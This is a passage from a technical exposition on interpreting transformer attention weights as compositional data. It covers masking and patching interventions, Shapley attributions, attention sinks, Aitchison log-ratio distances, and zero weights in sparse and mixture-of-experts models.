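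The indirect effect of the whole row requires none of these operations. Both rows are given, so we don't have to decide where any share goes, and swapping the base row for the changed one raises the output by 3.6. Dividing the 3.6 among the tokens is still ambiguous, because the split depends on the reference point for the values. The first token loses 0.4 of the weight and the third gains 0.4. Multiplying each change by the token's value attributes −0.4 to the first token and +4.0 to the third. Measuring values relative to the head's output of 2.8 attributes +0.72 to the first and +2.88 to the third. Both pairs sum to 3.6, as would the pair for any other reference point, because the changes in weight sum to zero.

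This also limits how we can interpret the gradient in attribution patching. The gradient for the base row gives the exact effect of changing the whole row. But its entry of 1 for the first token is the effect of raising that weight while holding the others fixed, which the softmax doesn't allow.

### Experiments that compare operations

Three 2026 studies apply more than one operation to the same model. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot by planning 50 actions at a time. They edited the start-of-input token, which receives much of the attention in many layers but has a short value vector. They compared the planned actions with and without each edit on 15 initial states from simulated kitchen tasks, and counted how often the robot completed its task in 250 separate episodes.

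| Edit to the start token | Median change in planned actions | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 107 |
| Masking | 0.036 | 116 |
| Zeroing the value | 0.238 | 140 |
| Using the value from another observation | 0.003 | 107 |

Zeroing changed the planned actions more than six times as much as masking. Zheng and colleagues interpret the start token's value as an approximately constant bias. Replacing it with the value from another scene does almost nothing because the two values are nearly the same, but removing it matters. This can't fully explain the gap between zeroing and masking, since both remove the value. Given the same inputs, each head's masked output is its zeroed output scaled up, so the gap must come from this scaling and how later computation responds to it.

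Zeroing, the bigger change, also helped more. It raised the success rate by 13.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7.0 to 19.4, and by 6.0 points in a second run. Masking raised it by 3.6 points, which is compatible with no effect. Zheng and colleagues saw the gain in only one trained version of the model and did not establish its mechanism.

Zheng and colleagues made similar edits to the first and last of the 50 action tokens. Masking these two tokens or zeroing their values changed the success rate by about 3 points. Keeping the attention weights but replacing the values with ones that pointed in the direction of another scene's values lowered it by 3 to 7 points. The same replacement on two other action tokens lowered it by 28 points. They use masking and zeroing to test whether the original values are necessary for success, and replacement to test whether wrong values do harm.

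The choice of operation seems to matter less in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026), which studied the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. Wu and Summa gradually weakened the most-attended tokens with a score bias, from η = 1 to 0. Separately, they left the weights alone and replaced the values with zeros, an average value, or a mixture of the old and new values. Neither series had a detectable effect on how well the images matched their prompts. In a larger test with 553 prompts, masking the most-attended token in each head also left the match essentially unchanged.

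But two flat curves don't show that two operations are equivalent, because the outcome may be insensitive to both. The images did change. On 64 prompts, masking the most-attended token altered their appearance about six times as much as masking a random token. When Wu and Summa masked the 10 or 50 most-attended tokens, the images also got lower scores from a model trained to predict human preferences than after random masking, while their match with the prompt stayed the same. The gradual series used only 32 prompts, too few to exclude a moderate loss of quality.

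Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders*, compared masking with an exchange of weights in two object detectors, DETR and DINO. In these models, slots attend to one another, and each slot can propose an object in the image. They identified the slot that best located an object and the runner-up. They then cut the runner-up's attention to the best slot. As a control, they cut a different slot's attention to the best slot. They did this for 710 images per model.

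Relative to the control, masking improved the runner-up's own prediction by 0.096 in DETR and 0.037 in DINO, on a scale from 0 to 1. It made the full set of predictions slightly worse, by 0.006 and 0.009. The alternative operation, applied after the softmax, swapped the runner-up's weight on the best slot with its weight on another slot, which left their sum unchanged.

Masking improved the runner-up's prediction more than the exchange did, by 0.081 in DETR and 0.035 in DINO. These differences are nearly as large as the masking effects themselves, which suggests that the exchange did very little. Renormalization isn't necessarily the cause, though. Zhang and Zhang paired each masking with the exchange closest in size, without looking at the outcomes, but the sizes don't match exactly. They also note that masking may push the model into a state that never occurred in training.

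### Naming the path

Lundborg and Pfister (2026) offer a general statistical way to deal with the ambiguity in *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data*. They study how an outcome depends on a composition, a list of non-negative shares that sum to one, such as the mix of microbes in a person's gut or the racial make-up of a school. They ask the researcher to choose a path along the simplex, the set of all valid compositions, and average the effect of moving along it, instead of asking for the effect of a share.

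Formally, a perturbation is a rule ψ(a, γ) that gives the new composition after moving a distance γ from a, with ψ(a, 0) = a. Let f(a) be the expected outcome for composition a. A *binary* perturbation jumps to an endpoint, and its average effect is

λ = (E[f(ψ(A, 1))] − E[f(A)]) / P(ψ(A, 1) ≠ A)

where A is a randomly drawn composition. The denominator is the proportion of compositions that the jump changes, so cases that were already at the endpoint don't dilute the result. A *directional* perturbation makes a very small move, and its average effect is the initial slope:

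τ = E[∂f(ψ(A, γ))/∂γ at γ = 0]

With observational data, we have to estimate f by regression, and Lundborg and Pfister stress that interpreting λ or τ as causal requires further assumptions. In a network, we can replace f(ψ(a, γ)) with Y(x, ψ(a, γ)), the model's output on the same prompt with the perturbed row. Each difference is then a causal effect of that change to the row, and we only have to choose which prompts to average over.

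Most of the operations above fit this scheme. Masking is a binary perturbation, which Lundborg and Pfister call a knock-out. Moving a whole share from one token to another is also binary, and their framework extends it to groups, such as moving all the attention from one sentence to another. Zeroing a weight without renormalizing doesn't fit, because the weights no longer sum to one.

The slope of a directional perturbation depends on both the path and the speed along it. Suppose we move the base row towards the row in which token j has all the attention, while the other weights keep their proportions. One natural speed raises the log-odds, log(aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ)), by one per unit, as adding 1 to the token's score does. The slope is then aⱼ(vⱼ − o). Another is a constant speed along the simplex that raises the token's weight by 0.5 per unit, which gives a slope of (vⱼ − o) / (2(1 − aⱼ)).

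| Initial slope of the output | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per unit of log-odds (or score) | −1.08 | +0.36 | +0.72 |
| Per 0.5 of attention weight | −2.25 | +0.86 | +4.0 |

The first token has the largest effect per unit of score, and the third has the largest effect per unit of weight. Because the third token's weight is only 0.1, a small rise in its score adds little attention, but each unit of attention it gains has a large effect. Lundborg and Pfister describe choosing a speed as choosing the units of the effect. If the units differ between tokens, the ranking can change as well.

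The framework also helps with summaries of a whole row, such as its entropy. Shihab and colleagues measured how their edit changed the entropy of attention rows. "The effect of entropy" is ambiguous in the same way as the effect of a weight. The rows (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) have the same entropy, but with the base values they give outputs of 2.8 and 7.3. Lundborg and Pfister instead define an effect unambiguously by moving each composition towards the one in which all shares are equal. In the base run, moving the row a tenth of the way there raises the output by 0.22.

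The scheme requires the researcher to state a path, though it doesn't determine which path is right. A phrase like "we ablated the token" leaves the path unstated.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, used earlier to split an effect between weights and values, can also divide a total payoff among several "players", such as tokens, by averaging over many possible removals. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that attention weights can't themselves be Shapley values, except when all tokens receive equal attention.

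Their proof starts from the fact that Shapley values add up to the total payoff. They reason that if attention weights are Shapley values, the payoff must be the sum of all the weights, and a token's value must be the total attention it receives. But the weights that each attending token assigns sum to one, however many other tokens are present. Such a token therefore always adds one to the payoff, so its Shapley value is 1 regardless of the attention it receives. A token that only receives attention, like an input embedding, adds nothing, because the other tokens get its share when it is absent. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, even if it receives most of the attention.

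The argument depends on redistributing an absent token's share among the remaining tokens. If we instead leave out the absent tokens and keep the other weights unchanged, the payoff of any group is the sum of its members' weights, and the weights are trivially Shapley values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use this second rule for attention flow, which treats weights as pipe capacities and finds the maximum flow through the network. They prove that these flows are Shapley values for tokens in the same layer, but they compute the flow once for the whole network and don't recompute it when a token is missing. The contrast between weights and flows therefore comes from the removal rule more than from any property of flow.

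A follow-up, *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), calls its own version of the correspondence trivial. It adds that the earlier construction may violate the Shapley condition that players who always contribute equally receive equal credit.

Averaging over orders doesn't determine where a share goes either. In the base run, we can define a group's payoff as the head's output when only that group's tokens are present, with zero for the empty group.

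| How tokens are removed | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Masking | −2.19 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 2.8 |

Both rows are valid Shapley values for the same head and input, but they rank the tokens differently, and only one shows the first token raising the output.

Shapley values do have one advantage over removing tokens one at a time. In an example from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, two tokens carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. Removing either one alone has no effect, so both look irrelevant, but their Shapley values are equal and above zero.

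### Attention that need not sum to one

Some models relax the constraint itself. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) compares several such designs. The simplest, "off-by-one" attention, adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax. This is equivalent to adding an imaginary token with a score of zero and a value of zero. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a learned version, in which each head has its own extra score b:

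aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weight given to the extra score contributes nothing to the output, so a head can attend to very little. In the base run, the exponentials were 6, 3 and 1. Off-by-one attention raises the total from 10 to 11, so the weights become 0.55, 0.27 and 0.09, and the output falls to 2.55.

Masking the first token still raises the output, now by 1.85, because the remaining tokens take over part of its share. But the head could now also produce the change that the −aⱼvⱼ formula describes, in which one token's weight drops to zero and the other tokens' weights stay fixed, because the extra position can absorb the share.

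Unlike in standard softmax attention, adding the same constant to every token's score now changes the weights, because the extra score stays fixed. A change in the row of weights can also interact with a change in the values even if all the values change by the same amount, because the weight changes no longer have to sum to zero.

Output gates, by contrast, leave the softmax weights unchanged and scale the result afterwards, as *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains. If a gate multiplies the head's output by 0.1, all the effects in the earlier table shrink to a tenth, and a token with 60% of the attention may hardly matter. The weights must still sum to one, so a researcher who removes a token's share has to say where it goes. The gate is also another mediator, and like the values, it depends on the input and multiplies the attention weights.

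Sigmoid attention passes each score through a sigmoid separately, so changing one score changes only one weight. With the scores of the base run, the weights are 0.86, 0.75 and 0.5, and the output is 8.86. Masking the first token or zeroing its value lowers the output by 0.86. The Shapley values of the head's output are the terms aⱼvⱼ, whichever way we remove tokens. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* lists other designs that replace the softmax, including some that apply a polynomial to each score and allow negative weights. In these designs, a weight has a definite effect on the head's output but is no longer a share of a total.

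## Log-ratio coordinates and the attention sink

In 1982, John Aitchison addressed the statistical problem of a fixed total by proposing to analyse the ratios between shares instead of the shares themselves. The ratio of two shares can be any positive number, and its logarithm can be any real number, so the fixed total does not restrict the logarithm.

Aitchison's reason was that shares often carry only relative information. *Compositional data analysis* (Greenacre, 2021) illustrates this with government budgets. Of Belgium's 2019 spending on defence, the economy, health and education, 35.8% went to health and 29.0% to education. Adding a fifth item, such as social protection, would lower both percentages, but the ratio of health to education spending would still be 1.23.

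Every token we add to a prompt takes some of the attention, so the existing weights shrink even if the ratios between them stay the same. *Modelling Attention with Aitchison Geometry* therefore compares weights with one another, to tell whether a model has lost focus in a long text or is only dividing its attention among more tokens.

Statisticians now count probabilities as compositions, and an attention row is formally a probability distribution. Aitchison's log-ratio methods for compositions therefore apply to it, provided that no weight is zero, since zero has no logarithm. Aitchison himself did not count probabilities as compositions in 1982, according to *40 years after Aitchison’s article “The statistical analysis of compositional data”* (Coenders, Egozcue and colleagues, 2023).

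### Log-ratios and attention scores

The centred log-ratio of a share is its logarithm minus the average logarithm in the row:

clr(a)ⱼ = log aⱼ − (log a₁ + … + log aₙ) / n

For the base row of the running example, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the logarithms are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and their average is −1.34. Subtracting the average gives the centred log-ratios, 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. A positive log-ratio means the share is above the row's geometric mean.

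There are two other common versions:

| Log-ratio | Coordinates of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.79, 1.10 | Compares every share with one reference share, here the third |
| Centred | 0.83, 0.14, −0.96 | Treats all shares alike |
| Isometric | 0.49, 1.18 | Describes the row with freely varying numbers and preserves distances |

The coordinates of the centred version always sum to zero, as *Flexible non-parametric regression models for compositional data* (2020) points out. The isometric version removes this constraint by using one coordinate fewer. Here the first coordinate compares token 1 with token 2, and the second compares the geometric mean of those two with token 3. We could have grouped the tokens differently, and Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex*, stress that this choice largely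 determines how easy the coordinates are to interpret. Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues (2023) consider ratios of geometric means so hard to interpret that they advise against treating isometric log-ratios as obligatory.

For attention, the centred log-ratios have a simple meaning. Let Z be the sum of the exponentials in the softmax and s̄ the average score in the row. Then

log aⱼ = sⱼ − log Z

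clr(a)ⱼ = (sⱼ − log Z) − (s̄ − log Z) = sⱼ − s̄

The centred log-ratio of a weight is its attention score minus the row's average score, as Lee (2026) also shows in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*. The base scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 average 0.96, and subtracting this gives 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96 again. The formula statisticians use to turn centred log-ratios back into shares is the softmax.

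### Changing one score

Any list of finite scores produces a valid attention row, so we can change one score and leave the others alone. A single score therefore meets the third condition for a mediator, which a single weight fails. The model also computes these scores directly, so changing one is a real intervention on its computation.

The score bias from the previous section multiplies the ratio of one token's weight to every other weight by η and leaves the ratios among the other weights unchanged. Adding log 2, or 0.69, to the third score in the base run changes the weights to 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182. The third token's weight has doubled relative to the others, the first is still twice the second, and the output rises from 2.8 to 3.45.

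Patching a single score from another run is less straightforward, because adding a constant to every score in a row changes the effect of the patch but not the row's weights. The weights in the changed run, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), could come from scores of 0.69, 1.10 and 1.61, or from the same scores plus 1. Putting the third score into the base run raises the output by 2.06 in the first case and by 4.01 in the second. Such a constant can easily arise in practice because, as Lee notes, a long query vector can raise a row's scores for all keys. Subtracting each row's average score before patching removes the constant, but the average depends on which tokens are in the row.

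### Attention sinks

In many heads, one token, usually the first, receives much of the attention whatever the text is about. This token is called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how Xiao and colleagues discovered sinks while trying to run language models efficiently on long streams of text. Keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache worked until the first few tokens dropped out, when the model's predictions became drastically worse. Also keeping the first four tokens solved the problem.

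Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, define a sink as a token whose weight exceeds a high threshold for a large fraction of queries, typically 30% to 50%. They say the first token usually receives 30–40% of attention, but Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, measured averages of 84% in Llama-3.2-1B and 86% in Llama-3.2-3B. These are shares of the attention to the first 64 tokens only, so the sink's share of the full row is lower.

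Researchers disagree about what sinks are for. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes one view that a sink lets a head do almost nothing, and another that it carries information about the whole input. Ruscio and colleagues see it as a fixed reference point for the other tokens' vectors. The evidence about how sinks form is more direct. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues trace them to unusually high variance in the first token's vector. They created sinks at other positions by changing the attention mask or amplifying a token's variance.

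Giving the model an explicit alternative to the sink doesn't always remove it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested the learned extra score that gpt-oss uses. The score absorbed most of the sink's attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others.

### Separating the sink from the content

A large sink can determine which heads look similar. Papamichalis and Ruane show this with three attention rows over a sink and two content tokens, A and B:

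| Token | Row p | Row q | Row r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| A | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Rows p and q both give A four times as much attention as B. Rows p and r give the sink the same share but have opposite preferences between A and B. Whether q or r is more similar to p depends on whether we keep the sink or drop it and renormalize:

| Measure | p and q, sink kept | p and r, sink kept | p and q, sink dropped | p and r, sink dropped |
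|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.969 | 0.996 | 1 | 0.471 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.193 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.259 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Aitchison distance | 1.10 | 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 |

Higher cosine similarity means that two rows are more alike, as do lower values of the other measures. The first three measures all rank r as the closest match when we keep the sink and q when we drop it. The Aitchison distance, which is the Euclidean distance between the rows' centred log-ratios, ranks q closest in both cases.

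Papamichalis and Ruane prove that the Aitchison distance splits exactly into two parts:

(Aitchison distance)² = (content distance)² + (difference in sink balance)²

The content distance is the Aitchison distance after dropping the sink. The sink balance is an isometric log-ratio that compares the sink with all the other tokens:

b = √((n − 1)/n) × log(sink's weight / geometric mean of the other weights)

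Rows p and q have a content distance of 0 and sink balances of 2.54 and 1.44, so all of the distance between them, 1.10, comes from the sink. Rows p and r have the same sink balance, so all of the distance between them comes from the content.

Only the content distance is always the same with and without the sink. If the sink's share in p and r rose above about 0.963, the full Aitchison distance would also pick r. The sink balance depends on how evenly the content weights are spread as well as on the sink's share. The rows (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) give the sink the same share but have balances of 2.36 and 2.78, because uneven content has a lower geometric mean. Reporting the sink's share is a simpler way to show how much attention it takes.

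Entropy has an exact split that does use the share. If s is the sink's share and π is the renormalized content, then

H(row) = H(s, 1 − s) + (1 − s) × H(π)

The first term is the entropy of the split between the sink and everything else. Row q has about twice the entropy of row p, 0.76 against 0.38, even though both rows divide their attention over the content in the same proportions. Papamichalis and Ruane therefore recommend reporting the sink's share and the content entropy separately.

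### How often the sink changes the answer

Papamichalis and Ruane tested nine language models and one image model, ViT-B/16. They averaged each head's rows into one row, drew 50,000 random sets of three heads per model, and asked which of two heads was more similar to the third. Dropping the sink changed the answer in 17% to 47% of cases, depending on the model and the measure. Unrelated answers would differ in about half of cases. The rates were lowest in the image model, where the sink received only 4% of the attention, and highest in the two Llama models, at 44% to 47%.

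The content distance gave the same result every time, by construction. Most of the stability comes from leaving out the sink rather than from using logarithms. When Papamichalis and Ruane dropped the sink, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the content distance ranked pairs of heads almost identically, with rank correlations of about 0.96 or higher. However, the most similar head still differed between the two measures for 13% to 27% of heads.

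Papamichalis and Ruane also repeated a 2019 analysis by Clark and colleagues that sorted BERT's heads into groups. In the clearest group, heads attend mainly to the separator token, as 68 of BERT's 144 heads do. When they dropped the separator and start tokens, this group largely broke up, and the new grouping matched the old one about as well as chance would. They call the group an artifact, which seems too strong, because those heads do attend to the separator. But the group reflects only how heads use the sink and doesn't show how they divide the rest of their attention.

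### Falling entropy during training

Engineers monitor the entropy of attention rows during training because very low entropy can accompany instability. Papamichalis and Ruane used checkpoints of five Pythia models to find out how much of the fall in entropy came from the content:

| Model size | Fall in entropy | Part of the fall not due to content entropy | Change in log-ratio spread of the content |
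|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.78 | 30% | 57% |
| 160M | 1.55 | 53% | 72% |
| 410M | 2.11 | 70% | 85% |
| 1B | 1.58 | 95% | 16% |
| 1.4B | 2.01 | 79% | 42% |

They attribute the part in the third column to the growth of the sink. If anything, this understates the sink's role, because they subtract the full fall in content entropy, while the formula multiplies that fall by 1 − s. Most of the apparent narrowing of attention in the larger models came from the sink taking a larger share, whereas most of it in the smallest model was a real narrowing among the other tokens.

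This exploratory analysis covered a single model family. Papamichalis and Ruane predicted in advance that the log-ratio spread of the content would stay roughly constant while entropy fell. The prediction held approximately at 1B and clearly failed at the three smallest sizes. The spread is the Aitchison distance from a row that attends to all content tokens equally, so it is very sensitive to tiny weights. This sensitivity may be why the spread changed by 85% at 410M while content entropy fell by only 0.6.

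The same split would help interpret the 42% rise in entropy that Shihab and colleagues measured after editing queries and keys. That rise could come from a weaker sink or from more even attention to the other tokens.

### Which heads are redundant

If two heads have nearly the same attention rows, one may be redundant. Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20% of heads most similar to another head and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The last column shows the results for two random selections of heads.

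| Model | Unpruned | Jensen–Shannon, sink kept | Jensen–Shannon, sink dropped | Content distance | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 2,094 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 187, 296 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.1 | 311 | 25.3 | 40.2 | 39, 309 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 111.5 | 28.1 | 30.3 | 30, 35 |
| GPT-2 | 43.5 | 74.5 | 106.3 | 104.7 | 314, 171 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.4 | 33.4 | 593 | 378 | 54, 47 |

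Keeping the sink gave very poor results in the Llama models. When every head gives the sink at least 80% of its attention, all pairs of heads have a cosine similarity above 0.94, so small differences decide which heads look redundant. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, however, keeping the sink worked better. The content distance did far worse than random selection in Pythia-1.4B, and it did worse than random selection in half of the comparisons across all models and pruning levels.

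The content distance did better when Papamichalis and Ruane compared heads only within a layer and kept one head from each similar pair. It was then the best method in both Llama models and Qwen, with perplexities of 45.0, 23.4 and 26.9, but in GPT-2 perplexity rose to 449. All these methods use only attention rows, so they can't distinguish heads that have similar rows but move different information through their value vectors.

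In the nine language models, whether it was better to drop or keep the sink depended on how much the sink's share varied between heads. Dropping it worked better when the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.36 or less, and keeping it worked better at 0.42 or more. This would make sense if differences in sink share distinguish types of head in some models but are mostly noise in others. The sink's average share doesn't predict which approach works, since it is 68% in both GPT-2 and Qwen.

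Papamichalis and Ruane then fixed these thresholds and tested them on three new models:

- **DistilGPT2** had a coefficient of 0.51, so the rule predicted that keeping the sink would work better. It did, with a perplexity of 105 compared with 1,161 after dropping the sink.
- **SmolLM2-135M** was at the boundary, with 0.42, so the rule made no prediction. Keeping the sink worked better.
- **OPT-125M** had 0.28, so the rule predicted that the within-layer content distance would be best. It gave a perplexity of 68.5, while the within-layer Jensen–Shannon divergence with the sink gave 57.1.

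The rule succeeded once and failed once, so Papamichalis and Ruane present it as a description of the original models, not as a way to choose a method.

### What log-ratios leave out

Log-ratios exaggerate changes in tiny weights. Suppose we add a fourth token with a value of 10 to the base run, and its weight rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001 while the other weights keep their proportions. The Aitchison distance between the rows before and after this rise is 4.0, but the output changes by 0.0007. The distance between the original base and changed rows is 1.9, but replacing one with the other changes the output by 3.6.

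Papamichalis and Ruane checked whether such weights dominate their results. Pairs of tokens in which the smaller weight was below one in a million contributed at most 4.6% of the squared content distance in GPT-2, and less than 1% in the other models. But a weight of 0.0001, which is above that cut-off, can still have almost no effect on the output.

Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, argue that log-ratios are optional when a composition is complete. Aitchison mainly had incomplete data in mind, such as rock samples in which a laboratory measures only some components, so each component's share depends on which others the laboratory measures. The hours of a day are a complete composition because their total is fixed at 24, and an hour of sleep means something by itself.

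A full attention row is complete in this sense because it covers every token available to the head, and the output depends on the shares themselves, not just on their ratios. The original scale is therefore usually more informative for studying the effects of attention weights. Log-ratios are better suited to studying the causes of the weights, because queries and keys affect the row through the scores.

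Log-ratios also don't determine which intervention to study. If we add log 2 to the score of token B in row p, its weight rises from 0.020 to 0.039, and 92% of that increase comes from the sink. The effect on the output mostly reflects the difference between B's value and the sink's. If we instead keep the sink at 0.90 and double B's weight relative to A's, the row becomes (0.90, 0.067, 0.033), and the effect depends only on the difference between the values of A and B. The first intervention shows the effect of B matching the query better, and the second shows the effect of the head moving weight from A to B.

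## Weights that are exactly zero

Log-ratios fail for any row that contains a zero, because zero has no logarithm. In a mixture-of-experts layer, most gate weights are zero. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts for each token, which leaves 56 weights at zero.

How to treat a zero depends on where it came from. In *Testing for a common subspace in compositional datasets with structural zeros*, Porro, Rapallo and Sommariva (2025) distinguish three kinds. A structural zero is a true absence, as when a family without children spends none of its budget on school services. A rounded zero is a positive amount too small to measure. A counting zero occurs when a sample happens to miss something rare. We read a network's weights directly, so counting zeros appear only in summaries, for example when the router selects an expert for none of 1,000 sampled tokens but would select it for others.

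### Sources of zeros in a transformer

| Source | Could the weight have been positive? | What a positive weight would test |
|---|---|---|
| Causal masking | Not for any input | What the head would do if it could read ahead |
| Top-k selection | Yes, if the expert had ranked higher | What the expert would contribute if it ran |
| Sparse attention, fixed pattern | Not for any input | What the head would do with a longer reach |
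| Sparse attention, chosen by content | Yes, if the token had ranked higher | What the head would do if the model had not skipped the token |
| Sparsemax or entmax | Yes, if the score had passed a threshold | How the head responds to a much better match |
| Numerical underflow | It is positive before rounding | Whether the rounding matters |

Causal masking sets the same weights to zero in the base run and the changed run, so these weights mediate no effect and we can leave their positions out of the row. A researcher with the whole prompt could still replace one of these zeros with a positive weight. But the head would then use information from a token that doesn't exist yet when the model generates text, so the result would describe a different kind of model.

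A zero weight from top-k routing is specific to one run, since another token might have activated the same expert. To give the expert a positive weight, we have to compute its output, choose its gate weight, and decide whether to drop another expert.

Sparse attention saves computation by skipping tokens. In some models, a head attends only to tokens within a fixed distance. In others, a small scoring component picks the tokens that each query may attend to, which is top-k selection applied to tokens. Restoring a skipped token is simpler than restoring a skipped expert, because the query and key already determine the token's score. If the model had skipped the third token in the base run of the running example, the attention row would be (0.667, 0.333, 0). Restoring the token would change the row to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is the reverse of masking it.

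Sparsemax and entmax replace the softmax with functions that can produce zeros by themselves. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from each score and turns negative results into zeros:

aⱼ = max(sⱼ − τ, 0)

where τ is the number that makes the weights sum to one. For the base scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, τ is 0.95 and the weights are 0.85, 0.15 and 0. The third token gets no attention until its score passes 0.95. Entmax is a family of functions that includes both the softmax and sparsemax. A common version halfway between them gives 0.74, 0.26 and 0, but now the third token only needs a score above 0.07. The zero alone doesn't show how close a token is to receiving attention.

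Underflow happens when a weight is too small for the computer's number format. In 16-bit half precision, the smallest positive number is about 0.00000006, so a token whose score is more than about 17 below the highest one gets a weight of zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gap has to be more than about 100. The format bfloat16, which is common in language models, covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers.

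### What stops working

A single zero weight makes every centred log-ratio in its row undefined. Each centred log-ratio is an attention score minus the row's average score. Masking sets one score to minus infinity, which makes the average minus infinity too.

Underflow is easy to deal with because the scores are still finite, so we can calculate the log-ratios from them instead of from the rounded weights. Router scores are positive even for experts that don't run, so we could calculate log-ratios from those too. But these log-ratios would describe how the router scores experts, including those that contribute nothing to the output.

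Zero weights also cause problems for gradient-based attribution. The gradient of a head's output with respect to a token's score is aⱼ(vⱼ − o), and its gradient with respect to the token's value is aⱼ. Both vanish when the weight aⱼ is zero. The gradient with respect to the weight itself is vⱼ, which does not vanish. For an unselected expert, the gradient with respect to the routing weight would be the expert's output, but the program never computes that output. Attribution patching therefore returns zero or no value for the expert, however much it would contribute if selected.

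An unselected expert's router logit can still have a gradient through the selected experts. In Ali and colleagues' example, the softmax gives four experts scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model runs the first two. If the model uses these scores directly as gate weights, raising the third expert's logit lowers the first two weights, with slopes of −0.08 and −0.06. If the model rescales the two selected weights to sum to one, both slopes are zero.

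Neither gradient includes the effect of a change in which experts are selected. If we raise the third expert's number by 0.41, it ties with the second expert at a score of 0.27. With any further rise, the third expert's gate weight jumps from 0 to 0.27 and the second expert's drops from 0.27 to 0. If their outputs are 10 and 4, the layer's output jumps by 1.6. Sparsemax has no such jump, because a token's weight rises gradually from zero once its score passes the threshold.

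Two runs may also use different experts. Suppose the gate weights are (0.571, 0.429, 0, 0) in the base run and (0.571, 0, 0.429, 0) in the changed run. We can still patch the changed run's gate vector into the base run if we also run the third expert there. But only the first expert has a positive weight in both runs, so there is no ratio between two experts' weights to compare across the runs.

### Replacing zeros with small numbers

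The usual remedy is to replace each zero with a small positive number. For example, masking the third token changes the base row (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.667, 0.333, 0), which contains a zero. In both rows, the first token has twice the weight of the second. The table shows the Aitchison distance between the two rows for different replacement values. It also shows the output of the masked row, which is exactly 2 when the zero is not replaced.

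| Replacement for the zero | Aitchison distance | Output of the masked row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.8 | 2.008 |
| 0.00001 | 7.6 | 2.00008 |
| 0.0000001 | 11.4 | 2.0000008 |

Replacing the zero with 0.0000001 instead of 0.00001 increases the distance by half but changes the output by less than 0.0001. Each further 100-fold reduction in the replacement adds another 3.8 to the distance, so the distance grows without limit as the replacement approaches zero.

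For gate weights, the value that replaces zero can affect the distance more than anything else. With a replacement of 0.00001, the distance between the two gate vectors above is 15.1, and with 0.0000001 it is 21.6. The distance is this large even if the second and third experts compute nearly the same thing, so that exchanging them would hardly affect the output. If the same two experts had stayed active but their weights had changed from (0.571, 0.429) to (0.05, 0.95), the distance would be only 2.4 with either replacement. Distances between gate vectors with different active experts therefore mostly reflect the number of experts that differ, multiplied by an arbitrary number.

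Porro and colleagues consider it unacceptable to replace structural zeros with small values. Replacement also changes each row's total, so the analyst has to rescale the row, which can affect the results. In a transformer, only zeros from underflow are suitable for replacement, and they don't need it because the scores are available.

We can also keep only the items with positive weights in both runs and renormalize. In the masking example, this leaves the first two tokens, and the distance is zero because their relative weights did not change. The distance doesn't reflect the lost token, even though losing it lowered the head's output by 0.8. Restricting to the shared items is better when the zeros are real and the question is about the balance among items that both runs use. We should then report how much weight each run gives to the excluded items. For the two gate vectors above, this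 is 43% in both runs, and only one expert is shared, so there are no relative weights to compare.

Porro and colleagues extend this idea to groups of compositions with different structural zeros. They arrange the isometric log-ratios so that the first few involve only the shared parts, then test whether the two groups vary mainly in the same directions. The method could be useful for comparing layers or tasks with a few stable patterns of zeros. It would be hard to apply to individual tokens in OLMoE, because each group needs many observations with the same pattern, and there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 experts from 64.

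Taking square roots instead of logarithms avoids the problem, since zero has a square root. The ordinary distance between the square roots of the base row and the masked row is 0.32. Porro and colleagues note that this departs from Aitchison's approach. That is a weak objection when we study effects on the output, because the original scale is usually more informative for them. Lundborg and Pfister's perturbations use that scale and allow zeros.

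### Bacterial shares as mediators

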